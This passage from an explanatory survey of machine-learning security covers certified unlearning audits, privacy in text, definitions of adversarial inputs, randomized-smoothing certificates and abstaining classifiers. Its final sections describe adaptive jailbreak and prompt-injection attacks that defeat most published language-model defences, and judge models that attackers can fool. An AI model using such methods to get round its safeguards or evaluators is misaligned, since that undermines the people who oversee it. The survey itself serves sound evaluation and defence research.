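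Thudi and colleagues go further and say that their result invalidates all existing approximate approaches. That seems too strong for certified deletion, which already compares the distributions that two algorithms produce. Leaving the model unchanged wouldn't generally meet that definition, even if training without Ann's data could occasionally produce the same parameters. But nobody can determine a distribution from one model, so, as Thudi and colleagues say, Ann still needs evidence that the hospital ran the certified algorithm.

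Forging is also harder with millions of parameters, because the substitute batch has to match the gradient in every one. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that a randomly chosen record almost never reproduces an update closely unless somebody has engineered the data. Thudi and colleagues forged standard models by sampling many batches and keeping the best match, but a small error remained. A verifier has to allow some error because different hardware gives slightly different results, so the danger depends on how much error it allows. Thudi and colleagues also called for verifiable computation, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows this up with zero-knowledge proofs of deletion. It defines forging as a security game and proposes defences against two published attacks.

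Even perfect deletion can expose the person who asked for it. Suppose the hospital publishes the average weight $m$ of 1,000 patients, then deletes Ann's record at her request and publishes the new average $m'$. The second figure is exactly what it would have been if she had never been a patient, so the deletion meets the strictest definition. But anyone who kept the first figure can calculate her weight as $1000m - 999m'$.

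### Whether deletion methods work

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested deletion methods against the certified definition. In each run they randomly picked half of a set of candidate batches, trained a model on those batches and the data to be kept, and then applied the deletion method. An auditor who saw only the final model had to say which batches had been deleted and which had never been used in training. The better the guesses, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be.

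For two methods with proofs, the audit found only very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, which are consistent with their guarantees. For methods without proofs, such as training the model to do badly on the deleted data, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. These figures cover the deletion of many batches at once, so you can't compare them with an $\varepsilon$ for one record, but a guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ that large would exclude almost nothing. Most certified methods, however, need a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say that only a handful of recent methods don't require convexity.

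A more common test checks whether a membership attack can still tell deleted records from records that the model never saw. If a random deleted record outscores a random unseen one about half the time, people conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted records. Gulati and Wunder tried this test on language models that they had retrained without the deleted records. The rate should have been close to 50%, but on a benchmark of books it was as low as 12%, so the test wrongly indicated that models had not forgotten the records.

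The comparison was flawed because the "deleted" and "unseen" books already differed before any retraining. The benchmark sorts books by whether the original model had probably seen them. In one case, Gulati and Wunder took the unseen books from the same pool as the deleted ones, and the figure rose from 26% to 52%.

They then judged three deletion methods on a combination of data and model where the test did work. Besides meeting the requirement on the membership score, a method had to change the loss on the deleted records at least half as much as retraining did, barely affect the other records, and keep the model useful. None of the settings they tried passed. Some badly damaged the model but would have passed on the membership score alone. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Gulati and Wunder don't claim that every method fails.

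Two other audits reached similar conclusions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared the internal representations of image classifiers and found that most deletion methods left differences larger than those among retrained models. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that most approximate methods did not satisfactorily protect either the deleted records or the records that were kept. Retraining and the certified methods are currently much better supported by evidence than the alternatives that need less computation.

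### Secrets in text

All of these definitions assume that someone can say what a record is. The hospital can, if it keeps one row per patient. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that text does not divide into records in this way.

In Brown and colleagues' main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob texts Charlie about it. Removing Alice's messages from the training data leaves Bob's reply, in which he asks about custody of her children. Removing the whole conversation between Alice and Bob leaves Bob's message to Charlie. Even differential privacy for everything Alice wrote would therefore not protect her secret. Brown and colleagues found a real case in the emails of the energy company Enron, where an employee had sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who may not have written any of the data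 herself.

A secret does not become less sensitive because more people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. A privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each journalist would weaken to $\varepsilon = 30$ for 300 of them together, which provides no meaningful protection.

Brown and colleagues want a model to reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, in which whether it is appropriate to share information depends on its subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it is shared. For example, a crisis counsellor may repeat a client's disclosures to an emergency service but not to a friend. Brown and colleagues see no way to make a model respect such norms, so they conclude that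 developers should train language models only on text intended for the public.

They are right that calling a model "privacy-preserving" can mislead people like Alice. But they also grant that differential privacy's formal guarantee holds however the records are related, and that it suits data in which each person contributes one sensitive record. They grant too that training with it protects a user better than training without it. These concessions support the reply that a limited guarantee can be worth having if people know its limits. Engineers who know that encryption needn't hide a message's length can pad their messages. Likewise, if Alice knows that a guarantee covers everything she wrote, she can work out that it doesn't cover Bob's message to Charlie. Salem and colleagues report that, in their early experience, written-out games help the people who have to approve a system discuss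 what it guarantees.

Contextual integrity is closer to what Alice wants, but there is not yet a way to determine whether a given model provides it. Villa and colleagues would express confidentiality as a predicate, a rule that takes the prompt, the context and the model's answer and returns true or false. Such a rule can take context into account, but someone would have to write down when Bob may mention the divorce. The remedy that Brown and colleagues propose similarly requires someone to decide what an author intended for the public, which they admit is hard. A chat service could promise today that its model would be almost the same without any one user's messages, but it couldn't honestly promise that the model won't reveal that user's secrets.

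## What counts as an adversarial input

Researchers agree that an adversarial input is one an attacker chooses to make a trained model err, but they define "err" in at least three ways. A model that is safe under one definition can be broken under another.

### Three conditions for a successful attack

Suppose an attacker changes an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$. Let $h$ be the model's prediction and $c$ the true label. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compare three conditions that people have used to define a successful attack.

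- *Prediction change*: the model's answer is no longer what it was, so $h(x') \neq h(x)$.
- *Corrupted instance*: the answer differs from the true label of the original input, so $h(x') \neq c(x)$.
- *Error region*: the answer is wrong for the altered input, so $h(x') \neq c(x')$.

Suppose the hospital diagnoses diabetes from a single blood value, on a scale where patients above 0 have the disease and patients below 0 don't. One patient's value is 0.3, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.4. A perfect classifier switches its answer at 0. If the attacker lowers the value to −0.1, the answer changes from "diabetes" to "healthy", so the attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But "healthy" is the true label for a value of −0.1, so the attack fails under the error-region definition. Against a useless classifier that always answers "diabetes", the same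 change fails under the first two definitions and succeeds under the error-region definition.

| Definition | Attack on the perfect classifier | Attack on the classifier that always answers "diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrupted instance | Succeeds | Fails |
| Error region | Fails | Succeeds |

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it guarantees a misclassification. This makes sense when the altered input is what the model has to judge, such as an email reworded by a spammer. The hospital's case is less clear. Lowering a number in a patient's record doesn't cure the patient, so the useful answer is still "diabetes", and the corrupted-instance definition describes the harm better. But no model given only the altered number could do better than the perfect classifier, because the record now looks exactly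 like a healthy patient's. A cryptographer would probably call this a trivial win and add a rule to exclude it, like the rule that both messages must have the same length.

The three definitions agree if the model labels the original input correctly and no change the attacker can make alters the true label. Then $h(x)$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are equal, so comparing $h(x')$ with any of them gives the same result. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity".

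Without truth proximity, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when two particular findings are both present, but the hospital's model has learned to require those two and 18 others. Each finding is present in half of all records, independently of the rest. A typical record then lacks about ten of the 20 findings, so an attacker has to change about ten entries to alter the model's prediction. But the attacker never needs more than three changes to make the prediction wrong. Adding the two findings that define the disease gives the record of a sick patient, and the model will still predict "healthy" unless all 18 irrelevant findings are present, in which case the attacker also removes one of those. The prediction-change definition therefore makes the model look at least three times as robust as it is.

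Diochnos and colleagues also prove a limit on robustness under the error-region definition. If inputs are strings of $n$ random bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who may change about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise its error rate to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes. The theorem doesn't apply to photographs or patient records, which aren't random strings.

### Small changes in place of the truth

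To apply the error-region definition, you have to know the true label of every input an attacker might produce. The hospital has labels only for the records in its archive.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that researchers therefore adopted a more convenient requirement. They allow the attacker only small changes and assume that a small change leaves the true label as it was. They can then use the label of the original input, which they have, in place of the label of the altered one, which they don't. The usual measure is the *robust error* of a model $f$:

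$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is a change } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\Delta) \neq y\big].$$

In words, it is the probability that a randomly drawn input $x$ with label $y$ can be changed by at most $\varepsilon$ so that the model outputs something other than $y$. This is the corrupted-instance definition, averaged over the data.

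The size $\|\Delta\|$ can be measured with any of several *norms*. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a common limit is 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

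Once the norm, the limit and the distribution of inputs are fixed, any model's robust error is a definite number. A requirement that this error stay below 10%, for example, is an exact specification, unlike Papernot's informal policy that a model should solve its task and nothing else. It is unclear, though, whether such a requirement specifies the right thing.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that repairing this with a measure of distance that matches human judgement is as hard as the original task. Under such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Given one past patient with each diagnosis, you could then diagnose a new patient by finding the closest past patient, who by assumption has the same diagnosis. The measure would therefore already give you a perfect classifier. Norms are easy to write down because they involve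 no knowledge of diabetes or of photographs, which is also why they can only roughly track the true label.

### Certificates from random noise

Attacking a model can show that its robust error is high but not that it is low. Showing that it is low requires *certificates*, which are proofs that a model's prediction stays the same for every change to the input within a stated set. Exact methods for finding certificates don't scale to large neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by certifying a new classifier built on top of the network instead of the network itself.

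Take any classifier $f$ and an input $x$. Make many copies of $x$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and run $f$ on all of them. The *smoothed* classifier $g$ returns the answer that $f$ gives most often. Suppose $f$ gives its most common answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same answer for every change to $x$ whose $\ell_2$ norm is less than

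$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

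The proof is easiest to picture with two possible answers. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and $f$ answers "diabetes" for 90% of the cloud. When the attacker changes $x$, the whole cloud shifts with it. The hospital's worst case is a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the movement, because no other shape would let the attacker carry as much of the cloud across. The centre of the cloud then starts 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. Until the centre reaches the boundary, more than half of the cloud is still on the "diabetes" side, so $g$ doesn't change its answer.

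This argument assumes nothing about $f$ and limits only the size of the attacker's change, so it holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and needs no hardness assumption. It resembles differential privacy in these respects, and Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from that field to derive the first certificates of this kind. Cohen and colleagues improved the radius and showed that nobody can improve it further without knowing more about $f$ than the two probabilities.

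For a neural network, no one can calculate $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. In 2019 they correctly classified 49% of the photographs with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 37% with a radius of at least 1, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise, and the classifier they used for a radius of 3 was right about only 44% of unaltered photographs.

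Even the largest of these radii is small. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker spreads a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 evenly over all of them, each number changes by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Certified and measured accuracy since 2019

Later methods first pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, a program that removes most of the noise, to make the copy easier to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits diffusion models, best known for generating images, with state-of-the-art results as denoisers. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method.

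*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims a much bigger gain on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. It measures changes to an image by the sum of their sizes (the $\ell_1$ norm). At a radius of 0.5, it reports 86.1% certified accuracy, against 69.8% for the best older method in its comparison. At a radius of 3, the figures are 81.0% and 29.2%. The method treats the network as linear near each input, so a certificate is a proof only if the error of that approximation is also bounded. Independent checks would be worthwhile before anyone relies on gains of this size.

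Researchers can report robustness to much larger changes if they measure it instead of proving it. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that a model called MeanSparse Swin-L correctly classifies 78.80% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and 62.12% when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, may shift every colour value by up to 4 steps. Many robust models do worse, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one that scores only 38.8% on a sample of 1,000 photographs. A shift of 4 steps everywhere has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6, which is 12 times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49%. But 62.12% is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed, as has happened with many earlier defences.

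*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. Robust error is measured against the original label, so these pictures still count as mistakes, though the models may not be at fault.

### Where norms and true labels come apart

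A limit on the norm can fail by leaving out changes that obviously don't matter. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that for most photographs this is a large change in any of the usual norms. A model could therefore have no robust error and still be fooled by the shift. Colour changes are another example. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites an attack that changed the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures but not their brightness, and reduced accuracy to below 10%, which is worse than guessing.

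The limit can also fail by allowing changes that alter the true label. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, which they chose because it was the only image task on which anyone had made models robust to large changes. For each of 100 test pictures, a program looked for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit permitted. One member of the team also altered 50 pictures by hand. The team then asked 40 people to label a mix of altered and ordinary digits.

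When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4), at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. The team then tested a model that was proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of the test pictures under any change within this limit. The model kept the original label on 96% of the program's pictures, but its labels matched those of the human labellers on only 63% of them and on only 12% of the handmade pictures.

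The proof was correct. Like the classifier that always answers "diabetes", the model still output the same answer after the right answer had changed. This counts as robustness under the corrupted-instance definition but as a mistake under the error-region definition.

A limit of 0.4 is arguably too large. It lets an attacker dim white ink to 0.6 and brighten a black background to 0.4, and at 0.5 the attacker could turn every picture into the same grey rectangle. A smaller limit solves only part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse on the researchers' pictures than a model with no defence.

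No single limit suits every input, either. With the hospital's blood value, a limit of 0.4 is too large for the patient at 0.3, because a model would have to answer "diabetes" at −0.1 to meet the requirement, which is wrong. The same limit is needlessly small for a patient at 5. A model could meet the requirement and still give the wrong answer at 4, where the patient clearly has diabetes.

A model this insensitive to changes in its input can still do well on ordinary tests, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the tidiness of the test data. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features work better than they should. The number of bright pixels, for example, is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of 0.4 don't disturb it. A model can rely on such clues without ever being shown the pictures on which they fail.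 Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

The evidence is weaker for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet category. However, changes to ImageNet images are usually limited to 4/255. They expect the problem to spread to other image tasks once people can train models that resist larger changes.

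### Attackers who have no reason to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues object to the usual assumptions about the attacker. They found well over fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker a randomly drawn input and let them change it slightly. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could detect, but couldn't find a compelling example.

Their examples suggest that real attackers have other constraints. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and only want to see the fight. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image draws it from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could put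 carefully designed stickers on it, but knocking it over works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

They propose describing attackers by what they have to preserve. The streamer must preserve the content, someone evading face recognition near a security guard must not look suspicious, and the phone thief doesn't have to preserve anything. Anyone who tampers with the hospital's records probably faces the same constraint as the person near the guard. The altered record has to look plausible to a doctor but doesn't have to be within 0.4 of the original in any norm.

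These rules are much more realistic but harder to make exact. Whether a record looks plausible depends on which doctor reads it and how busy that doctor is. An evaluator can check a norm in a fraction of a second, but checking plausibility would require a study with human judges, like the one Tramèr and colleagues ran for 150 pictures.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends robustness to norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and certificates as a way out of the cycle of attacks and defences. The first claim is sound if the limit is small enough that no permitted change alters the true label. Every failure counted in the robust error is then a real misclassification, so a model that fails the test is insecure by any definition. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, because the test doesn't cover larger changes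 or inputs that attackers build from scratch.

### What a certificate tells the hospital

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. Their main point is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that wrong predictions can have certificates too. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same answer with a probability of 0.75. Every answer would get a certificate, even though most of them could be wrong.

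Suppose a record arrives at the hospital, and the smoothed model answers "healthy" with a radius of 0.64. This proves that every record within 0.64 of it would also get the answer "healthy". If the hospital knows that nobody can alter a record by more than 0.5, it knows that any tampering did not change the answer. But if an attacker can alter records by 1, the model might have diagnosed diabetes from the original record, and the altered record's certificate is just as good as a genuine record's. The hospital doesn't learn whether "healthy" is correct in either case. Published figures for certified accuracy count only correct answers, which researchers can identify because they have the labels, but the hospital has no label for a new patient.

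An attacker can also switch to a different norm. A certificate in the $\ell_2$ norm covers a sphere around the input, but a change that is tiny in the $\ell_\infty$ norm can move the input well outside that sphere if it alters every number. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to avoid searching regions that contain no adversarial inputs, so they advise owners to show certificates only to trusted people.

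They warn that certificates may amount to "security theater" if people take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other precautions. They grant that incomplete protection is still an improvement, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. This is a reasonable guess, but they offer no evidence about how people who buy or run such systems interpret certificates. The theorem is true even if people misread the certificate, but it doesn't establish any connection between the model's answer and the right one, and describing the certificate better wouldn't change that.

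### Letting the model abstain

Shafi Goldwasser, who had defined semantic security with Micali, later worked on a definition that needs no norm. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any inputs but also lets the model decline to answer.

The model has to be able to abstain because some inputs have nothing in common with the training data, so any answer would be a guess. It also has to receive the test inputs as a batch. If it processed each input separately, an attacker who found one input it gets wrong could submit that input 100,000 times and cause an error every time, but in a batch the repetition is easy to detect.

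Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Choose a class of possible rules and train a model $h$ from that class on $n$ labelled records.
2. Take a batch of $n$ unlabelled records, any of which the attacker may have replaced.
3. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training records but disagrees with it on many records in the batch.
4. If there is one, refuse to answer wherever the two rules disagree, and go back to step 3 with the records that are left. If there isn't, stop and answer the rest with $h$.

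Suppose the hospital's rule is a threshold on the blood value. In its training data, all the healthy patients are below −0.3 and all the diabetics are above 0.2. Training might put the threshold at 0, but any other point in the gap would fit the data equally well. If an attacker submits thousands of records with a value of 0.1, the model would label them diabetic, but a threshold at 0.15 would label them healthy and still classify every training record correctly. The algorithm therefore gives no answer for the attacker's records.

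If the true rule belongs to the class, the algorithm gives few wrong answers. The true rule fits all the training records, so it agrees with $h$ on them. If $h$ were wrong about many of the records the algorithm still accepts, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on those records, so the search in step 3 would have found a suitable rule and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also refuses few honest records, because it never refuses a training record and honest records in the batch come from the same distribution as the training records.

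With probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the attacker does, wrong answers make up at most a share $\beta$ of the batch, and so do refusals of records that the attacker left alone. Here

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of rules is. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, $\beta$ is about 6%. The attacker may know the training data, the model and the algorithm, and may have unlimited computing power.

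This is an error-region guarantee, because it compares the model's answer with the true label of the altered record. Goldwasser and colleagues don't need to know that label because they assume that the true rule is in the class. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, a variant of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it accepted. Most of the letters it refused were adversarial or, when the training data had only lower-case letters, capitals.

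To get this guarantee, the hospital has to collect a large batch of records before it receives any answers. That might suit a nightly check of the day's records, but not a patient in the emergency department. The algorithm may refuse every record the attacker has touched, leaving someone else to diagnose those patients. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals can also fall unfairly on groups with little training data, and advise against using the method in such cases. The method also needs far more data than ordinary learning. Because $\beta$ shrinks only with the square root of $n$, halving it takes about four times as many records. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can do substantially better.

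The assumption about the true rule is the hardest to accept. The rule must stay the same between training and use, and it must belong to a class simple enough for $\beta$ to be small. To be more confident that the class contained the true rule, the hospital could choose one with a VC dimension of a million, but it would then need more than 50 million records for the theorem to give any guarantee. A smaller class gives a better bound, but nobody knows whether it contains the rule for who has diabetes.

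## Attack success rates and the missing hardness assumption

Most published defences against adversarial inputs have neither a certificate nor a theorem like Rejectron's. Their designers report how often the attacks they tried succeeded, and readers have to judge the defence by that figure. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019) compared such figures with those in older fields of security. He credited the comparison to David Evans, whose *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018) included a similar table that also covered proofs.

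| Field | Typical attack success rate | Rate that counts as a break | Proofs, according to Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ | Required |
| Systems security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ | Common |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ | "Making progress?" |

A random guess at a 128-bit key is right with probability $2^{-128}$. Someone who had made a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a billion of finding the key. In a later interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that cryptographers would call AES broken if an attack found a key in $2^{127}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$. The attack would still be hopelessly slow, but they would probably start thinking about a replacement, because attacks only get better. In machine learning, a defence in the last row fails about half the time, and people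 call a defence broken only when it always fails.

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The cryptographic figure is the success rate that people believe no attacker can exceed with a fixed amount of work. The machine learning figure is the share of test inputs on which the best attack so far succeeded, with no fixed limit on the work. But the gap between the figures is far too large for this difference to matter much. Carlini says that an attacker facing a model that is 70% accurate under attack should try four times. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. The ImageNet model with 62.12% measured robust accuracy does better, but AutoAttack still defeats it on about a fifth (roughly $2^{-2}$) of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

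### Before Shannon

In the same talk, Carlini asked whether machine learning security was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He answered "maybe not" and compared it instead to cryptography before Shannon. His first reason was the success rates. His second was a set of pictures, two of which had the same $\ell_2$ distortion, presumably to show that the norm doesn't measure what people care about.

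Before Shannon, nobody had defined exactly what it meant for a cipher to keep a secret. In the 1990s cryptographers had good definitions, but the designers of SSL failed to use them. Carlini's claim is about half right for adversarial inputs. Robust error is an exact definition, but it is a substitute for the one people want, and no model comes close to meeting it on photographs. The claim doesn't fit privacy at all, because differential privacy has had both a definition and algorithms that meet it since 2006.

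By the time of the interview, which looks back on 2024, Carlini's median prediction was that models would remain roughly as vulnerable as they were, and that engineers would have to build systems that tolerate the models' mistakes. He also suggested a more hopeful comparison with AES, a cipher that came out of decades of attacks and repairs and has no proof of security. He thinks the same process might work for machine learning, but expects it to be harder because a model has to be useful first and secure second, while a cipher only has to resist attack.

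### Why a classifier has no key

When the hospital encrypts a message to the clinic, the message is hard for an eavesdropper to read because the hospital and the clinic share a random key that the eavesdropper doesn't have. Everything else can be public, and the hospital can quickly replace a leaked key.

A classifier usually contains nothing like this. The hospital can keep its model's parameters confidential, but training sets them to fit the data, not to be unpredictable. Anyone who trains a model on similar data is likely to get one with similar weaknesses. Evans gave figures for attackers who could see a model's outputs but not its parameters, and who had their own models to practise on. These attackers tried to make undefended image classifiers give a particular wrong answer, and succeeded at least 98% of the time on three standard datasets. They needed about 30,000 queries per success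 on ImageNet, but fewer than 300 on each of the two simpler datasets, where more than 60% of the inputs they had prepared on their own models worked on the target directly.

Adding a random secret doesn't necessarily help. Evans and his colleagues built a detector that simplifies an image, for instance by reducing the number of shades, and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes too much. They tried choosing one of the detector's thresholds at random each time. Attackers who prepared for several thresholds at once still succeeded, though their changes to the images were about 30% larger on average. A cipher's key is also a random number, but the cipher's design makes it extremely hard to decrypt a message without the key.

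Ciphers also give an attacker no sign of progress. A key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. But an adversarial input that almost works usually lowers the model's confidence in the right answer a little, so the attacker knows which way to continue.

The remaining difference is how many people have tested the underlying assumption. Cryptographers rely on a few hardness assumptions that experts around the world have tried to refute, so each new system built on them benefits from that work. Each new machine learning defence in effect rests on its own conjecture that nobody can get around its mechanism, and few people may ever test it. Carlini said in the interview that, as of about a year earlier, papers he had co-written had probably broken more image classifier defences than everyone else's combined. One defence, published at a leading security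 conference, had taken him an hour or two to break.

### What an exact threat model achieved without a proof

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. The version of Evans's detector without the secret threshold caught 98.2% of adversarial digits when the attackers didn't know it existed. When they knew about it and could make changes of any size, they evaded it up to 68% of the time. These figures belong to different threat models, so if a paper reported only "98.2% detection", readers would have to guess which threat model it meant.

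In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner published adaptive attacks on the defences that had just appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini counts 13 defences in his slides, of which the attacks broke seven. The rest either held up or were outside the scope of the study. He estimates that about half of a typical paper was evaluation, so the designers hadn't been careless.

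These refutations were decisive because the claims were exact. Suppose the designers of a model claim that it classifies 80% of a set of test images correctly, even if an attacker who knows everything about the model changes every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A sceptic can refute this by publishing altered images that bring the accuracy below 80%. Anyone can subtract the originals, confirm that no value has moved by more than 8 steps, run the model and count the mistakes, without having to trust the sceptic or understand the attack. The designers can't object that the attacker knew too much, because their claim allowed the attacker full knowledge of the model.

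An exact limit on the attacker also helps people notice a bad test. Carlini recommends several such checks. Measured accuracy should never rise as the permitted change grows, and it should fall to 0% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. If accuracy levels off at 40% instead, the attack is faulty, and the accuracy figures for smaller changes are probably too high.

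All this makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make models robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites several later rounds of broken image defences, including work by Tramèr and others from 2020. It says that variants of known, simple attacks regularly defeat defences from top conferences.

They then tested 12 recent defences for language models in the same way. The defences were against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injection, in which someone else hides instructions in content that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the prompt injection defences, a standard fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded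 more than 95% of the time. A competition with over 500 human participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much it cost to defeat. They rightly argue that a defence which a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours doesn't offer hardness in the cryptographic sense. But a hospital would also want to know the cost of an attack. A defence that raises it from a few pence to several thousand pounds would stop many attackers, and readers can't tell such a defence from one that does nothing if they see only a success rate. Cryptographers' explicit bounds for symmetric encryption always state the attacker's resources alongside the chance of success.

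### Language models are harder to secure and to test

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Its starting point is that even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

One reason the new problems are harder to solve is that strong attacks are harder to generate automatically. With images, a defender can generate them and train the model to resist them. Text consists of separate words and word fragments, so an attacker can't move smoothly from one prompt to another, and the methods used for images work poorly. People still find attacks that automatic methods miss, using techniques such as role play or long conversations. Defenders therefore train mostly against attacks they already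 know. Text also has no natural limit on the attacker like the limit of 8 steps out of 255 on changes to pixel values, so there is no fixed set of changes for a certificate to cover. Some threat models also allow the attacker to retrain the model.

Attacks on language models are harder to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, where anyone could count the mistakes. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge, and a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Human judges don't fully solve the problem, because non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A model that refuses every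 request is perfectly safe, so researchers also need to measure how much a defence reduces usefulness, which is hard. Companies often change their models without saying so, which makes experiments difficult to repeat.

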